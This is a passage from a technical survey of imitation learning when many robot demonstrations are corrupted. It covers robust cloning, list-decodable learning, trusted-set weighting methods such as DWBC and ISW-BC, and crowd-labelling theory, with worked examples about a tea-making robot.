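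They got the opposite result on the small grid, where their method ignored the three random demonstrations and learned a policy that was 92% accurate from the two correct ones. They explain that random actions raise the entropy, which makes them easier to detect. A random walk can also leave the same square in different directions on two visits, so it can add entropy even on its own, whereas a consistently wrong demonstration does not.

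Other successes at or above 50% also involved scattered errors. In the pooled recordings from which Sasaki and Yamashina reached the expert's level, an average of 52.5% of the actions came from lapses. Their uniform noise interferes little when a robot has several joints, because the wrong actions are spread so thinly that they hardly ever agree. Suppose that each joint accepts commands between −1 and 1 and that the expert's commands have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the pooled data, the peak density of the expert's actions is then about seven times the density of the noise for a single joint, and more than 200,000 times for six joints that vary independently.

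*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* reports BeamRider scores for a learner that also practiced in the game. The scores show no clear trend between noise rates of 1% and 50%, and even the lowest is more than four times the demonstrator's.

*DIDA* (2024) reports learning from expert recordings that are all noisy by training a network to extract features that reflect the task but not the noise. The clean share is technically zero, but each recording still comes from an expert doing the right task, unlike a recording in which the demonstrator leaves out the tea bag.

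Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, corrupted between 20% and 100% of the recordings in four simulated tasks. Their method weights each recording by how closely it resembles a separate set of clean ones. It kept over 80% of its performance on clean data at corruption rates of up to 60%, while plain cloning lost performance roughly in proportion to the corruption and kept about half. To corrupt actions, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range, which produces large but scattered errors.

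Pandian and Baheri's result at 100% corruption is harder to explain. With every action in the main dataset corrupted, their method scored above 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 2,500 for cloning. But they use the clean set only to compute weights, never to train the policy. If every corrupted recording gets the same low weight, the weighted loss is the cloning loss times a constant, so both losses have the same best policy. The advantage must come from differences in weight among the corrupted recordings, or from something the paper doesn't describe. The theory doesn't cover this case either. The bias from capping the weights disappears only if the cap is at least 1/(1 − ε), which is infinite at 100% corruption. Their cap of 2 is large enough only up to 50% corruption.

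The table lists the highest corruption rate in each paper's main tests. The rates are not directly comparable, because some papers count demonstrations and others count individual actions or pairs.

| Paper | Highest rate tested | What was corrupted | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20% | state-action pairs | random or extreme actions |
| Sojib and Begum | 40% | demonstrations | failed attempts |
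| *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* | 40% | states and actions | Gaussian noise |
| *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* | 43% | state-action pairs | weaker policies |
| Sojib and colleagues | 43% | demonstrations | non-experts' attempts |
| Hussein and Begum | 44% | videos | skipped steps or unusual order |
| Yu and colleagues | 50% | actions | random, paired or state-dependent |
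| *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* | 50% | actions | random |
| Sasaki and Yamashina | 52.5% on average | actions | random |
| Hussein and colleagues | 60% | demonstrations | random |
| Hussein and colleagues | above 50% | demonstrations | opposite actions |
| *DIDA* | 100% | demonstrations | noise |
| Pandian and Baheri | 100% | demonstrations | noise and other damage |

In this list, coherent errors clearly outnumbered correct behavior only in the test with opposite actions, where every method failed. The paired errors Yu and colleagues tested are also coherent, because each action is always mistaken for the same other action. At the highest rate they tested, 50%, the correct action and its substitute are equally common, so the recordings alone give no reason to prefer either.

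### Whether the training data reveal the failure

An engineer who trained on the 40 correct and 60 identical wrong recordings would see nothing unusual. The cloning loss is 0.67, the same as with 60 correct and 40 wrong. BCND assigns 88% probability to its most likely action in both cases. Entropy weighting gives an entropy of zero, and the median objective also reaches its ideal value of zero.

Testing on held-out recordings can even make the wrong policy look like an improvement. If the held-out data contain the same mixture, a policy that always puts the bag aside, and so never makes tea, agrees with 60% of the recorded actions. The cloned policy, which chooses at random in the same proportions as the data, agrees with only 52% (0.4² + 0.6²).

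Removing the recordings with the highest loss is no better, because it removes the correct ones first. Under the cloned policy, each correct action has a loss of 0.92 and each wrong action has a loss of 0.51.

The calibration error that Yu and colleagues use can't reveal the corruption rate either. It rose with the noise in their study of behavior cloning, but they had first trained the model on clean expert demonstrations. Suppose a model has learned from clean data to drop the bag every time. It is 100% confident, and if 60% of the recordings show something else, its calibration error is 0.6, which is the corruption rate. A model trained on the corrupted recordings would be 60% confident that the bag goes aside and would match those recordings 60% of the time, so its calibration error would be zero. The error would also be zero at any other corruption rate, so this test can't replace knowing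 which data are clean.

The recordings show that people disagreed, and by how much. If a method discards or down-weights 40% of the data, an engineer can watch one recording from that 40% and one from the rest. When the mistake is a missing tea bag, anyone who knows how to make tea will see which group is wrong.

Sometimes even an expert can't tell by watching which demonstrations a robot can reliably imitate. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) studied demonstrations that all succeeded but used strategies of varying reliability. For example, a person may be able to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, while a robot that copies the grip often drops it. They note that such weaknesses may not be visible until the robot tries to imitate the demonstrations.

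Running the policy and recording whether it succeeds can reveal the problem, but a robust method may make this test less informative. In the tea example with 40 correct recordings, an ordinary cloned policy succeeds in about 40 of 100 attempts, and comparing its successes with its failures shows that the robot succeeds when it drops the bag. A policy that always follows the majority fails all 100 attempts, so the engineer learns that something is wrong but never sees the robot do it right. This is one reason to run an ordinary cloned policy before trying a robust method. Chen and colleagues likewise start with a policy that can reproduce the full range of demonstrated behavior, and filter the demonstrations only after watching it succeed and fail.

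## What can be learned when clean data are a minority

If 40 recordings are correct and 60 leave out the tea bag, a learner can tell from the recordings that there are two groups, but not which group is right. It could return two policies, one that uses the bag and one that doesn't. If it knows that at least 40% of the recordings are clean, it can be sure that one of the two policies is correct.

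Theorists call this list-decodable learning. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that cannot recover a garbled message with certainty may return a short list of possible messages. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodably solvable with m answers and error β if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within β of the truth.

The list can be short because every answer on it needs enough data to support it. If at least a fraction α of the data is clean, at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the clean one. For α = 0.2, the limit is five groups.

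A list of policies also helps when there are several correct ways to do the task. In the earlier pool, the clean recordings split into groups of 35 and 25, and the other 40 left out the tea bag. Setting α to 0.25 allows the list to include a policy for each of the three groups, and two of those policies make tea.

The user still has to supply α. Underestimating it makes the list longer but doesn't remove the right answer, whereas overestimating it may exclude the clean group.

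### Why corrupted data cannot hide a clean minority

Charikar and colleagues reason that corrupted data either resemble the clean data and shift the answer only slightly, or look different and form a separate cluster.

A calculation with the water-pouring example makes this precise. Take a group of pours in which a share α is clean, and let g be the distance between the clean mean and the mean of the whole group. The clean pours alone contribute at least αg² to the group's variance, so

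g ≤ (standard deviation of the group) / √α.

If the group's standard deviation is no more than σ, the standard deviation of clean pours, the clean mean is within σ/√α of the group's mean. For σ = 3 milliliters and α = 0.2, that bound is 6.7 milliliters. An adversary can move the group's mean further from the clean mean only by spreading the group out, and the extra variance shows that the group needs splitting or trimming.

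Charikar and colleagues prove a similar result for points described by d numbers each. Given at least d/α points, their algorithm returns on the order of 1/α candidate means, and with high probability one of them is within

O( σ √(log(2/α)/α) )

of the true mean. Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the clean data in any direction. It measures how much clean points differ from one another, and the corrupted points have no effect on it. If α is at least 0.51, a single answer is enough.

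The error does not grow with the number of dimensions. If each point consists of 100 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 3, a typical clean point is about 30 from the mean, but σ is still 3.

The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Give every data point its own estimate of the answer, and fit all the estimates together while keeping them inside one small ellipse.
2. Remove the points that distort the ellipse most. Its shape is the only way for corrupted points to influence the estimates of clean ones.
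3. Cluster the remaining estimates and repeat the procedure within each cluster.
4. Return one answer per cluster.

### Choosing from the list with verified points

Charikar and colleagues also define a semi-verified model, in which the learner gets the same untrusted data plus k points known to be clean. In the tea example, one verified demonstration that includes the bag is enough to choose between the two policies.

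Each model can be turned into the other. About log m verified demonstrations are enough to find the right policy in a list of m candidates. Suppose the right policy agrees with every verified demonstration, while each wrong policy agrees with any given one with probability at most q. A wrong policy then agrees with all k verified demonstrations with probability at most qᵏ, and the chance that at least one wrong policy does so is at most (m − 1)qᵏ. The table shows how many verified demonstrations are needed for 95% confidence when q is one half.

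| Candidates | Verified demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 25 | 9 |
| 3,125 | 16 |

Choosing between candidate policies takes many more verified demonstrations if the policies rarely differ. In the empty-kettle example, the kettle was empty in 3 of 90 clean demonstrations. Choosing between two policies that differ only when the kettle is empty would take 89 verified demonstrations.

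A method that needs k verified points can also be used without any, but it then yields a list of about (1/α)ᵏ candidates, where α is the fraction of the data that is clean. The learner draws k points at random from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they were verified, and repeats. For α = 0.2 and k = 2, both points are clean in 4% of draws, so the list has about 25 candidates. However, 25 draws include a clean pair only 64% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes 74 draws. The list grows quickly with k, reaching about 3,125 candidates at k = 5.

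### From averages to predictions

Cloning predicts an action from a state, which is harder than estimating a mean. The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers any convex loss. From untrusted data alone, their algorithm finds a small region containing parameters whose loss exceeds the best possible by at most

O( S r / √α ),

where r is the radius of the set of allowed parameters and S measures how much the gradients of the clean points vary. To get a short list instead of a region, they need the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at some minimum rate in every direction. Otherwise the learner needs verified points, though for some losses one is enough.

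The bound is useless for logistic regression, the simplest form of behavioral cloning with two actions. Both S and r are around 1, so at α = 0.4 the bound is about 1.6, while a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 has a loss of only 0.69.

In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied classification when most of the data are corrupted, a setting they describe as previously unexplored. Their algorithm returns a single classifier instead of a list. The classifier's error on clean data is at most Q · opt, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Here Q is the ratio of all the data to the clean data, or 1/α, and opt is the share of the whole dataset that the best allowed classifier gets wrong.

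The factor Q appears because all of the best classifier's mistakes could fall on clean points. If that classifier gets 4% of the data wrong and α is 0.2, it may be wrong about 20% of the clean data. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt.

This does not resolve the ambiguity of coherent errors. With 40 correct and 60 identical wrong actions in the same state, opt is 0.4 and Q is 2.5, so the bound is 100%. The bound is more useful when the corrupted examples come from other states or mostly agree with the clean ones. The algorithm also has to know the distribution of clean inputs, which in imitation learning is the distribution of states the expert visits.

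Linear regression with a minority of clean data is easier when the learner knows which samples came from the same source. Without that information, the known algorithms take time proportional to the dimension d raised to a power that grows with 1/α, where α is the clean share of the data, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) assumes instead that the data come in batches and that a share α of the batches is genuine. With about 1/α samples per batch, its algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns on the order of 1/α² candidate solutions.

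*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) shortened the list to order 1/α and reduced the batch size to order α^(−δ), for any constant δ > 0. With α = 0.04 and δ = 1/2, the minimum batch falls from 25 samples to 5, ignoring constants. A smaller δ requires more batches and stronger assumptions about the inputs.

This theory is the closest to imitation learning, where a batch could be all the recordings from one demonstrator. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the problem becomes straightforward when a batch has about as many samples as the model has parameters, because one genuine batch is then enough to fit the model. However, the theory assumes that samples within a batch are independent, and successive steps of a demonstration are not.

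### Crowds in which most people are wrong

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, showed that the clean share can be extremely small if each person answers several questions. They consider n yes-or-no questions and reviewers who each answer a random r of them. A share α of the reviewers is good and gets each answer wrong with probability p, while the others may conspire. Given the true answers to some randomly chosen questions, the algorithm recovers nearly all the rest as long as

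α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

If each reviewer answers ten questions and the good reviewers never err, one good reviewer in 1,000 is enough. If they err 10% of the time, the required share rises to one in 357.

The method compares how often reviewers give each of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers to ten questions. If more than one reviewer in 1,024 is good, the correct combination makes up more than 1/1,024 of the responses, so the algorithm can rule out any combination that doesn't. Repeating this for every set of ten questions leaves only a few substantially different ways to answer all n, and the algorithm uses the verified answers to choose among them. At or below that threshold, the bad reviewers can make all 1,024 combinations equally common, so the responses give no information about which one is correct.

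If reviewers judge whether recordings are clean, the number of reviewers needed grows roughly as nʳ, where n is the number of recordings and r is the number of judgments per reviewer. With 1,000 recordings and two judgments each, the method needs on the order of a million reviewers, more than a quarter of them good. With ten judgments each, it needs around 10³⁰. The number of verified answers needed does not depend on n, but for the fast version of the algorithm it grows as 2²ʳ, which is about a million when r is 10.

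*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) gives a more efficient method for training a classifier. It cites a survey in which more than 60% of people confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). Majority voting on such a question makes the data worse.

One method uses the size of the majority to decide when to consult an expert. Suppose 80% of workers may be adversarial, and the other 20% are wrong at most 1% of the time. At most 80.2% of workers can then be wrong about any question, so an answer that more than 80.2% agree on is correct. If the majority is smaller, the algorithm asks the expert. At least 19.8% of workers disagree with the majority in this case, so whichever side is right, the expert's answer shows that at least 19.8% of workers are wrong, and the algorithm drops them.

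The number of questions for the expert does not grow with the amount of data to label. But the reliable workers must be very accurate, with an error rate below α/16, or 1.25% in this example.

To use this in imitation, an engineer could show many people the same state and ask what the robot should do next. Ordinary recordings are less suitable because each demonstrator reaches different states. A mistake also changes the states that follow, whereas Zeng and Shen assume that only the answers are corrupted, not the questions, which here are the states.

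### More accurate lists

With a list of about 1/α answers, even the best answer may be far from the truth. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the error is at least of order √log(1/α), and no list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can do better. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved in November 2025 that a longer list can achieve any error β. Its length is

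L = exp( O( log²(1/α) / β² ) ),

whatever the number of dimensions, and only the constant in the exponent can be improved.

Counting the plausible candidate means shows why accuracy requires a longer list. A candidate is plausible if a Gaussian centered on it could make up a share α of the data. When the plausible candidates are far apart, at least half of each Gaussian lies closer to its own center than to any other. Each candidate is therefore the closest one to at least α/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/α candidates. Candidates that are close together can share data, so many more can be plausible at once.

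The learner can then use about (log L)/β² trusted points to pick an answer from the list. The table shows only the trend, because it is calculated with α = 0.25 and the hidden constants set to 1.

| Error β | Length of the list | Trusted points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁸³ | 19,000 |

Averaging trusted points alone would take about d/β² of them. The list therefore reduces the number needed only when d is larger than log L, which is about 8 for an error of 0.5 and 190 for an error of 0.1.

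The untrusted dataset must also be huge. The theorem requires at least exp(L) points, a number with more than 900 digits even for an error of 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe the running time as polynomial when α and β are fixed. That is true as d grows, but the result shows what is possible in principle and does not provide a practical method.

### A list of policies

No published work appears to apply list-decodable or semi-verified learning to policies or reward functions. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar name but concerns reproducibility. It presents algorithms that are likely to return one of a small number of results when rerun on new data.

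*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) aims to learn a single policy from corrupted data. It uses a version of the swap argument to prove that some loss is unavoidable in this setting. Returning two policies, one for each of the indistinguishable tasks, would avoid that particular loss.

The batch results suggest how a method for imitation might work:

1. Treat each demonstrator's recordings as a batch, and choose a cautious estimate of α, the share of demonstrators who are reliable.
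2. Clone a policy from each batch, or from several similar batches if one is too small.
3. Keep a policy only if there is a share α of the batches that it fits better than any clearly different policy does. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a test like this to shorten their list.
4. Choose among the remaining policies using trusted demonstrations or trials on the robot.

A result by Foster and colleagues covers the last step if the list of m candidates contains the expert's exact policy and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Picking the policy with the lowest cloning loss on n trusted demonstrations then gives a total reward that falls short of the expert's by order R log(m)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward and n counts whole demonstrations, not steps. With 25 candidates and 32 demonstrations, the shortfall is about a tenth of R if the constant factor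 is 1.

Choosing among m candidate policies by running trials takes more work than choosing with trusted demonstrations, because each trial tests only the policy that is running, while each demonstration tests every candidate. The number of trials therefore grows with m, and the number of demonstrations with log m. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that robot evaluations typically use only 10 to 60 trials per setting, partly because someone has to reset the scene each time. Testing 25 candidates at 20 trials each would take 500 trials.

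Snyder and colleagues developed a test for comparing two policies that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial and stop once they are clear. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods, and it can be extended to more than two policies by comparing them in pairs. Coherent mistakes may take very few trials to detect, since a tea-making policy that never uses a tea bag fails every time. Trials can also reveal compounding errors that don't show up when a policy only has to match recorded actions.

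### Where the theory stops applying

Neural networks break several of the assumptions. Their losses are not convex, and two networks can behave identically with very different parameters, for instance when the same hidden units are in a different order. Clustering by parameters, as Charikar and colleagues do, could therefore put two copies of the same policy in different clusters. Clustering by the policies' actions would avoid this, but Charikar and colleagues' proof does not cover that method.

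Their result for means also requires a lot of data: d/α points, or 5 million for a million parameters and α = 0.2. An engineer could instead describe each recording with 50 numbers, cluster the recordings and clone a policy from each cluster, which would need only 250 recordings. But at α = 0.2 the error bound is 3.4σ before multiplying by the hidden constant. For clustering to separate the faulty recordings, leaving out the tea bag would therefore have to change those 50 numbers by several times the normal variation between clean recordings.

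Lists of whole policies also work badly when people make mistakes at different steps. Suppose a task has ten decisions, and each person independently gets each one right 40% of the time. Only about one recording in 9,500 is then entirely correct, so a list that has an entry for every group that small could have 9,500 entries. If all the mistakes at a given decision are the same, it is far easier to keep two options for each decision and use one trusted demonstration that includes all ten to identify the correct options. This requires dividing the recordings into matching decisions, which can be difficult, as GiB's subtasks show.

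Most of these theorems assume that an adversary can add data but not remove clean data. Charikar and colleagues note that if the adversary can replace points, their bounds worsen by a factor of at most 1/√α. But those bounds limit only average error, so they offer little protection in rare states, where such an adversary can replace every clean example.

The verified points must also come from the same distribution as the clean data. If an expert records every trusted demonstration with a full kettle, no number of them can distinguish a policy that fills an empty kettle from one that tips the empty kettle over the cup.

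## Using a small clean set or other evidence of quality

Most practical methods use the trusted demonstrations from the start, rather than building a list of policies and choosing from it. A classifier learns to tell these demonstrations apart from the unlabeled ones, and its output determines how much each state-action pair counts in behavior cloning.

### From a classifier to a weight

The basic procedure has three steps:

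1. Label every trusted pair 1 and every unlabeled pair 0, and train a classifier c(s, a) on equal numbers of both.
2. Give each unlabeled pair the weight w = c/(1 − c).
3. Clone a policy from the unlabeled data by minimizing Σ −w log π(a|s).

Suppose that a pair makes up a share e of the trusted data and a share u of the unlabeled data. For that pair, the classifier maximizes

e log c + u log(1 − c).

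At the maximum, e/c = u/(1 − c), so

w = c/(1 − c) = e/u.

The density ratio is e/u, where e is a state-action pair's share of the trusted data and u is its share of the unlabeled data. Multiplying u by this ratio gives e, so the weighted data have the same proportions as the trusted data.

In the earlier example, 40 people drop the tea bag into the cup and 60 put it aside. If we add five trusted recordings that all show the bag going in, then e is 1 and u is 0.4 for dropping the bag, so c is 0.71 and the weight is 2.5. For putting it aside, e is 0 and so is the weight. The policy therefore drops the bag every time. It would do the same if only one unlabeled recording in 100 were correct, because that recording's weight would be 100, so the method doesn't need a clean majority.

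In this example, though, cloning the five trusted recordings would have worked just as well. The unlabeled data help only where the trusted set has gaps, and the classifier has to generalize to those gaps. Li, Xu and colleagues prove in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* that a classifier that stores a separate value for every pair gives zero weight to any pair outside the trusted set, so the result is identical to cloning the trusted set alone. But a classifier that has learned from blue cups that the bag should go in can also give high weights to correct recordings with white cups.

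### Importance weighting

Li and colleagues use this density ratio in a method called ISW-BC, which adds the trusted recordings to the unlabeled ones before weighting. They compare upper bounds on the reward lost by three approaches. With N_E trusted recordings and |S| possible states, cloning the trusted set alone loses at most on the order of |S|T²/N_E. Cloning everything without weights adds a loss that doesn't shrink with more data, because the policy keeps copying wrong actions. For ISW-BC, the bound is of order

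|S|T² / (N_E + N_S/μ),

where N_S is the number of unlabeled recordings. The number μ measures how much rarer the expert's behavior is in the unlabeled data than in the expert's own, in the state where the difference is largest. If 20% of the unlabeled recordings come from the expert, μ is at most 5. Ten trusted and 1,000 unlabeled recordings are then worth at least 210 trusted ones.

The theorem assumes that the classifier's features let it separate all expert-like pairs from the rest, and that the user knows the cutoff weight below which to discard a pair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to find such features. Their experiments used neural networks and no cutoff.

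The experiments tested the method on four simulated walking and running tasks with a single trusted recording. In one test, the unlabeled data came from an agent's training history and were mostly at expert level. In the other, the data were 10 expert recordings and 5 in which random actions replaced the expert's. The table shows average scores, where 100% is the expert's reward.

| Method | Mostly expert-level data | 10 clean and 5 corrupted recordings |
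|---|---|---|
| Cloning the trusted recording | 38% | 38% |
| Cloning everything | 92% | 35% |
| DemoDICE | 94% | 49% |
| DWBC | 44% | 62% |
| ISW-BC | 94% | 69% |

ISW-BC did best or tied for best in both tests, although DWBC beat it on two of the four tasks with corrupted data. Two thirds of the unlabeled recordings in that test were clean, so the results don't show how ISW-BC would perform with a corrupted majority. The tests on five Atari games don't show this either, because only a quarter of the unlabeled data had random actions. ISW-BC scored 36% on those games, compared with 32% for cloning the trusted data and 27% for cloning all the data.

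### DemoDICE

DemoDICE, a method from 2022, also weights pairs by comparing them with trusted data, but it keeps the policy close to the unlabeled data as well. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, write out its objective. It looks for the behavior d that minimizes

KL(d ‖ e) + β KL(d ‖ u),

among all the behaviors that some policy could produce. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets the importance of the unlabeled data.

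The second term can magnify small errors. For a single decision, the solution is proportional to e^(1/(1+β)) · u^(β/(1+β)). Suppose β is 1, 60% of the unlabeled recordings show the bag being put aside, and a slightly inaccurate classifier implies that the expert puts it aside 1% of the time. The solution then puts the bag aside 11% of the time, compared with 1% if β were zero.

### Discriminator-weighted cloning

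Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, start from a problem with the labels in the basic procedure. All the unlabeled data count as negative examples, including the good ones, so a powerful classifier may learn to score every unlabeled pair as 0. Their method, DWBC, uses a corrected loss for the classifier D:

η E_trusted[−log D] + E_unlabeled[−log(1 − D)] − η E_trusted[−log(1 − D)].

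The last term compensates for good pairs among the negative examples. Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives D = η e/u. If η equals the clean share α, this is the probability that an unlabeled pair is clean. In the tea example, it is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 for dropping the bag and 0 for putting it aside. DWBC also gives the classifier the current policy's log π(a|s) as an input so that the classifier and policy can each improve the other. The formula is then only approximate.

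DWBC limits its classifier's output D to between 0.1 and 0.9 and gives each unlabeled pair the weight 1/(1 − D). Even a pair that is certainly bad has a weight of about 1.1, while a good pair has a weight of at most 10. In a state that only the unlabeled data cover, the correct action must therefore make up at least 10% of the data to outweigh a single alternative, even if the classifier is perfect. This requirement is much weaker than a clean majority.

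Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on data with very few clean recordings. They divided ten expert recordings between the trusted set and the unlabeled set, then added 1,000 recordings of random movement to the unlabeled set, so at least 99% of its recordings were bad. The table shows scores averaged over four simulated walking and running tasks, scaled so that the expert's reward is 100 and a random policy's is 0.

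| Trusted recordings | Cloning the trusted set | Cloning everything | BCND | DemoDICE | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 67 | 10 | 5 | 53 | 82 |
| 4 | 58 | 11 | 7 | 56 | 74 |
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

BCND failed, as expected of a method that follows the most common action. DWBC did better than cloning the trusted set at every size.

There were always ten expert recordings in total, so a perfect classifier would lose nothing as the trusted set shrank. With a single trusted recording, DWBC came close to this ideal on Hopper and Walker2d, scoring 87 and 90, but it scored only 26 on Ant and 3 on HalfCheetah.

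On four harder tasks with a simulated robot hand, the data consisted of 100 expert recordings and 1,000 from weak policies. With 70 trusted recordings, DWBC averaged 64 and cloning the trusted set averaged 69. The unlabeled data brought no benefit on average in this case, mainly because DWBC did badly at opening a door. With 40 trusted recordings, DWBC averaged 66 and cloning averaged 48. With 10, DWBC averaged 28 and cloning averaged 15, but DWBC did well only at turning a pen.

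The minimum size of the trusted set therefore depends on the task. One verified recording can be enough to tell two groups of demonstrations apart, but the classifier may need many more to recognize good behavior throughout a long task.

### Weighting whole recordings

Pandian and Baheri, whose results with corrupted actions came up earlier, give each recording a single weight instead of weighting pairs. Their trusted set is 20% of the expert recordings. They also report that noise in the states hardly affected their method. On Walker2d the method scored between 6,000 and 6,500 at every corruption rate, while cloning fell from 6,500 to 4,500. They didn't vary the size of the trusted set.

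To avoid bias, the cap C on the weights must rise with the corruption rate, reaching at least 10 at 90% corruption. But raising the cap loosens the paper's bound, which includes the classifier's average error multiplied by (1 + C)². This factor is 9 when C is 2 and 121 when C is 10. With C at 10, an average error of 0.01 in the classifier's output is enough to make the bound larger than the largest possible loss.

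Pandian and Baheri's experiments also suggest that the classifier can respond to corruption that is irrelevant to cloning. When they inverted the rewards in some recordings, their method kept only 80% to 90% of its baseline performance on two tasks. Cloning doesn't use rewards, so inverting them should have had no effect. But the classifier takes whole recordings as input, including the rewards, and may have given low weights to recordings with good actions.

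The main data were also "medium" datasets, which come from partly trained agents, while the trusted recordings came from an expert. The classifier may therefore have learned to separate data by skill level as well as by corruption.

### Poor coverage

A small trusted set may not show every correct way to do the task. In the earlier pool of 100 recordings, 35 people put the tea bag in first and 25 poured the water first. If an engineer verifies five clean recordings chosen at random, there is an 8% chance that all five use the same order. If they do, the classifier has no evidence that the other order is also correct.

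*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that methods that look for resemblance to the expert can't use good behavior that differs from the few expert demonstrations. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) proposes weighting a demonstrated action by whether it is better than what the current policy would do. Under this weighting, filling an empty kettle would count as useful even if every expert demonstration starts with a full one. But the learner has to estimate which actions are better without seeing rewards, which is harder than measuring resemblance.

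Examples of known mistakes can also help. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) builds a comparison method by extending DWBC with a second classifier, trained on bad demonstrations, and subtracting its output from the first classifier's. An unusual but correct demonstration resembles neither the clean set nor the bad one, so it scores near zero, while a known mistake gets a negative score.

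### A classifier that overfits

When the trusted set is small, a classifier can memorize it and score everything else as bad. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that such methods overfit easily, so it generates additional training data. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that the classifier's decision boundary tends to become biased when unlabeled data greatly outnumber expert data, so it adds a regularization term when training the classifier.

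The classifier can also pick up irrelevant differences. If someone recorded all the trusted demonstrations in the morning, the light from the window may separate the two sets better than the tea bag does. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained directly on images from Atari games tended to focus on the background. It worked better when it used the visual features the policy had already learned for choosing actions. On the walking tasks, they found it crucial to penalize classifiers whose output changes sharply between similar pairs.

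*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on five simulated robot tasks with camera input. The trusted set had 300 or 400 recordings. The unlabeled set was one to three times as large and came from agents with success rates between 0% and 91%. Average success was 49% for cloning the trusted set, 50% for ISW-BC, 44% for DemoDICE and 28% for DWBC. DemoDICE and DWBC did worse than cloning on all five tasks, even though the trusted set was far larger than in the earlier experiments.

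Wu and colleagues' own method, SSDF, succeeded 56% of the time. Instead of training a classifier to separate the two sets, it first trains a network on all the recordings to fill in missing images, movements and actions. It then compares each short segment of an unlabeled recording with its closest match in the trusted set and keeps those that are similar enough, so it can use the good parts of a failed attempt. But pouring water into a cup without a tea bag looks almost the same as pouring it into a cup with one, so a measure based on images could easily rate the mistake as similar enough to keep.

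### A contaminated trusted set

The trusted set may also contain errors. Suppose that one of the five trusted recordings puts the tea bag aside, while the unlabeled set is still 40% correct. The weights become 0.8/0.4 = 2 for dropping the bag and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for putting it aside. The weighted data then match the trusted set, so the policy drops the bag 80% of the time instead of 40%. But if the unlabeled set were 90% correct, the same trusted set would lower the policy's accuracy from 90% to 80%.

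A cutoff can correct this if the trusted set is cleaner than the rest. Suppose 30% of the trusted recordings and 20% of the unlabeled ones are correct. The weight is then 1.5 for the correct action and 0.875 for the wrong one, so keeping only pairs with a weight above 1 selects the correct action. As with RIL-Co, the difference between the two clean shares determines which action is selected, and neither set needs a clean majority. However, a small difference is hard to detect with few recordings. The trusted set would need about 80 recordings for a gap of ten percentage points to be twice the sampling error.

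An attacker who gets one recording into the trusted set can do more damage in a rare state than in a common one. If the attacker's recording is the only trusted one with a red mug, the classifier may give high weights to all the planted recordings like it.

### Confidence labels

Instead of verifying whole recordings, people can estimate the probability r that each state-action pair came from an expert. If α is the clean share, Bayes's rule gives e = ru/α, where e is the density of the expert's data and u is the density of all the data. Weighting each pair by r/α therefore recovers the expert's distribution. Two methods from 2019 need these confidence labels for only part of the data. 2IWIL learns to predict the missing labels and uses the confidences as weights in GAIL. IC-GAIL skips the prediction and trains the policy so that its behavior, mixed with estimated non-expert behavior, matches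 the demonstrations.

Neither method needs a clean majority, but the labels have to be accurate when clean data are scarce. Suppose people cautiously give a confidence of 0.9 to correct actions and 0.1 to wrong ones. The weighted policy is then right 86% of the time if 40% of the recordings are correct, but only 32% of the time if 5% are correct.

*Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* objects that confidence scores and preferences have to come from an oracle, which is usually hard and expensive to arrange. Both methods also build on GAIL, so the policy has to be run in the environment during training.

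### Rankings and comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two recordings is better than to score either one. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (2023) studies a weak form of this comparison, in which people can only roughly say that one recording looks more expert than the other. In some pairs, both recordings are equally good or equally bad, so the preferred recordings still include errors.

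A short calculation shows why this can be enough. Suppose that a person sees random pairs of recordings, picks the better one, and guesses when they are equally good. The preferred recording is wrong only if both are, and the rejected one is correct only if both are. With a clean share of 40%, the preferred pile is therefore 64% correct and the rejected pile 16% correct. The two piles have different known mixtures of the same two groups, so subtraction recovers the expert's distribution:

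ρ_expert = (0.84 ρ_preferred − 0.36 ρ_rejected) / 0.48.

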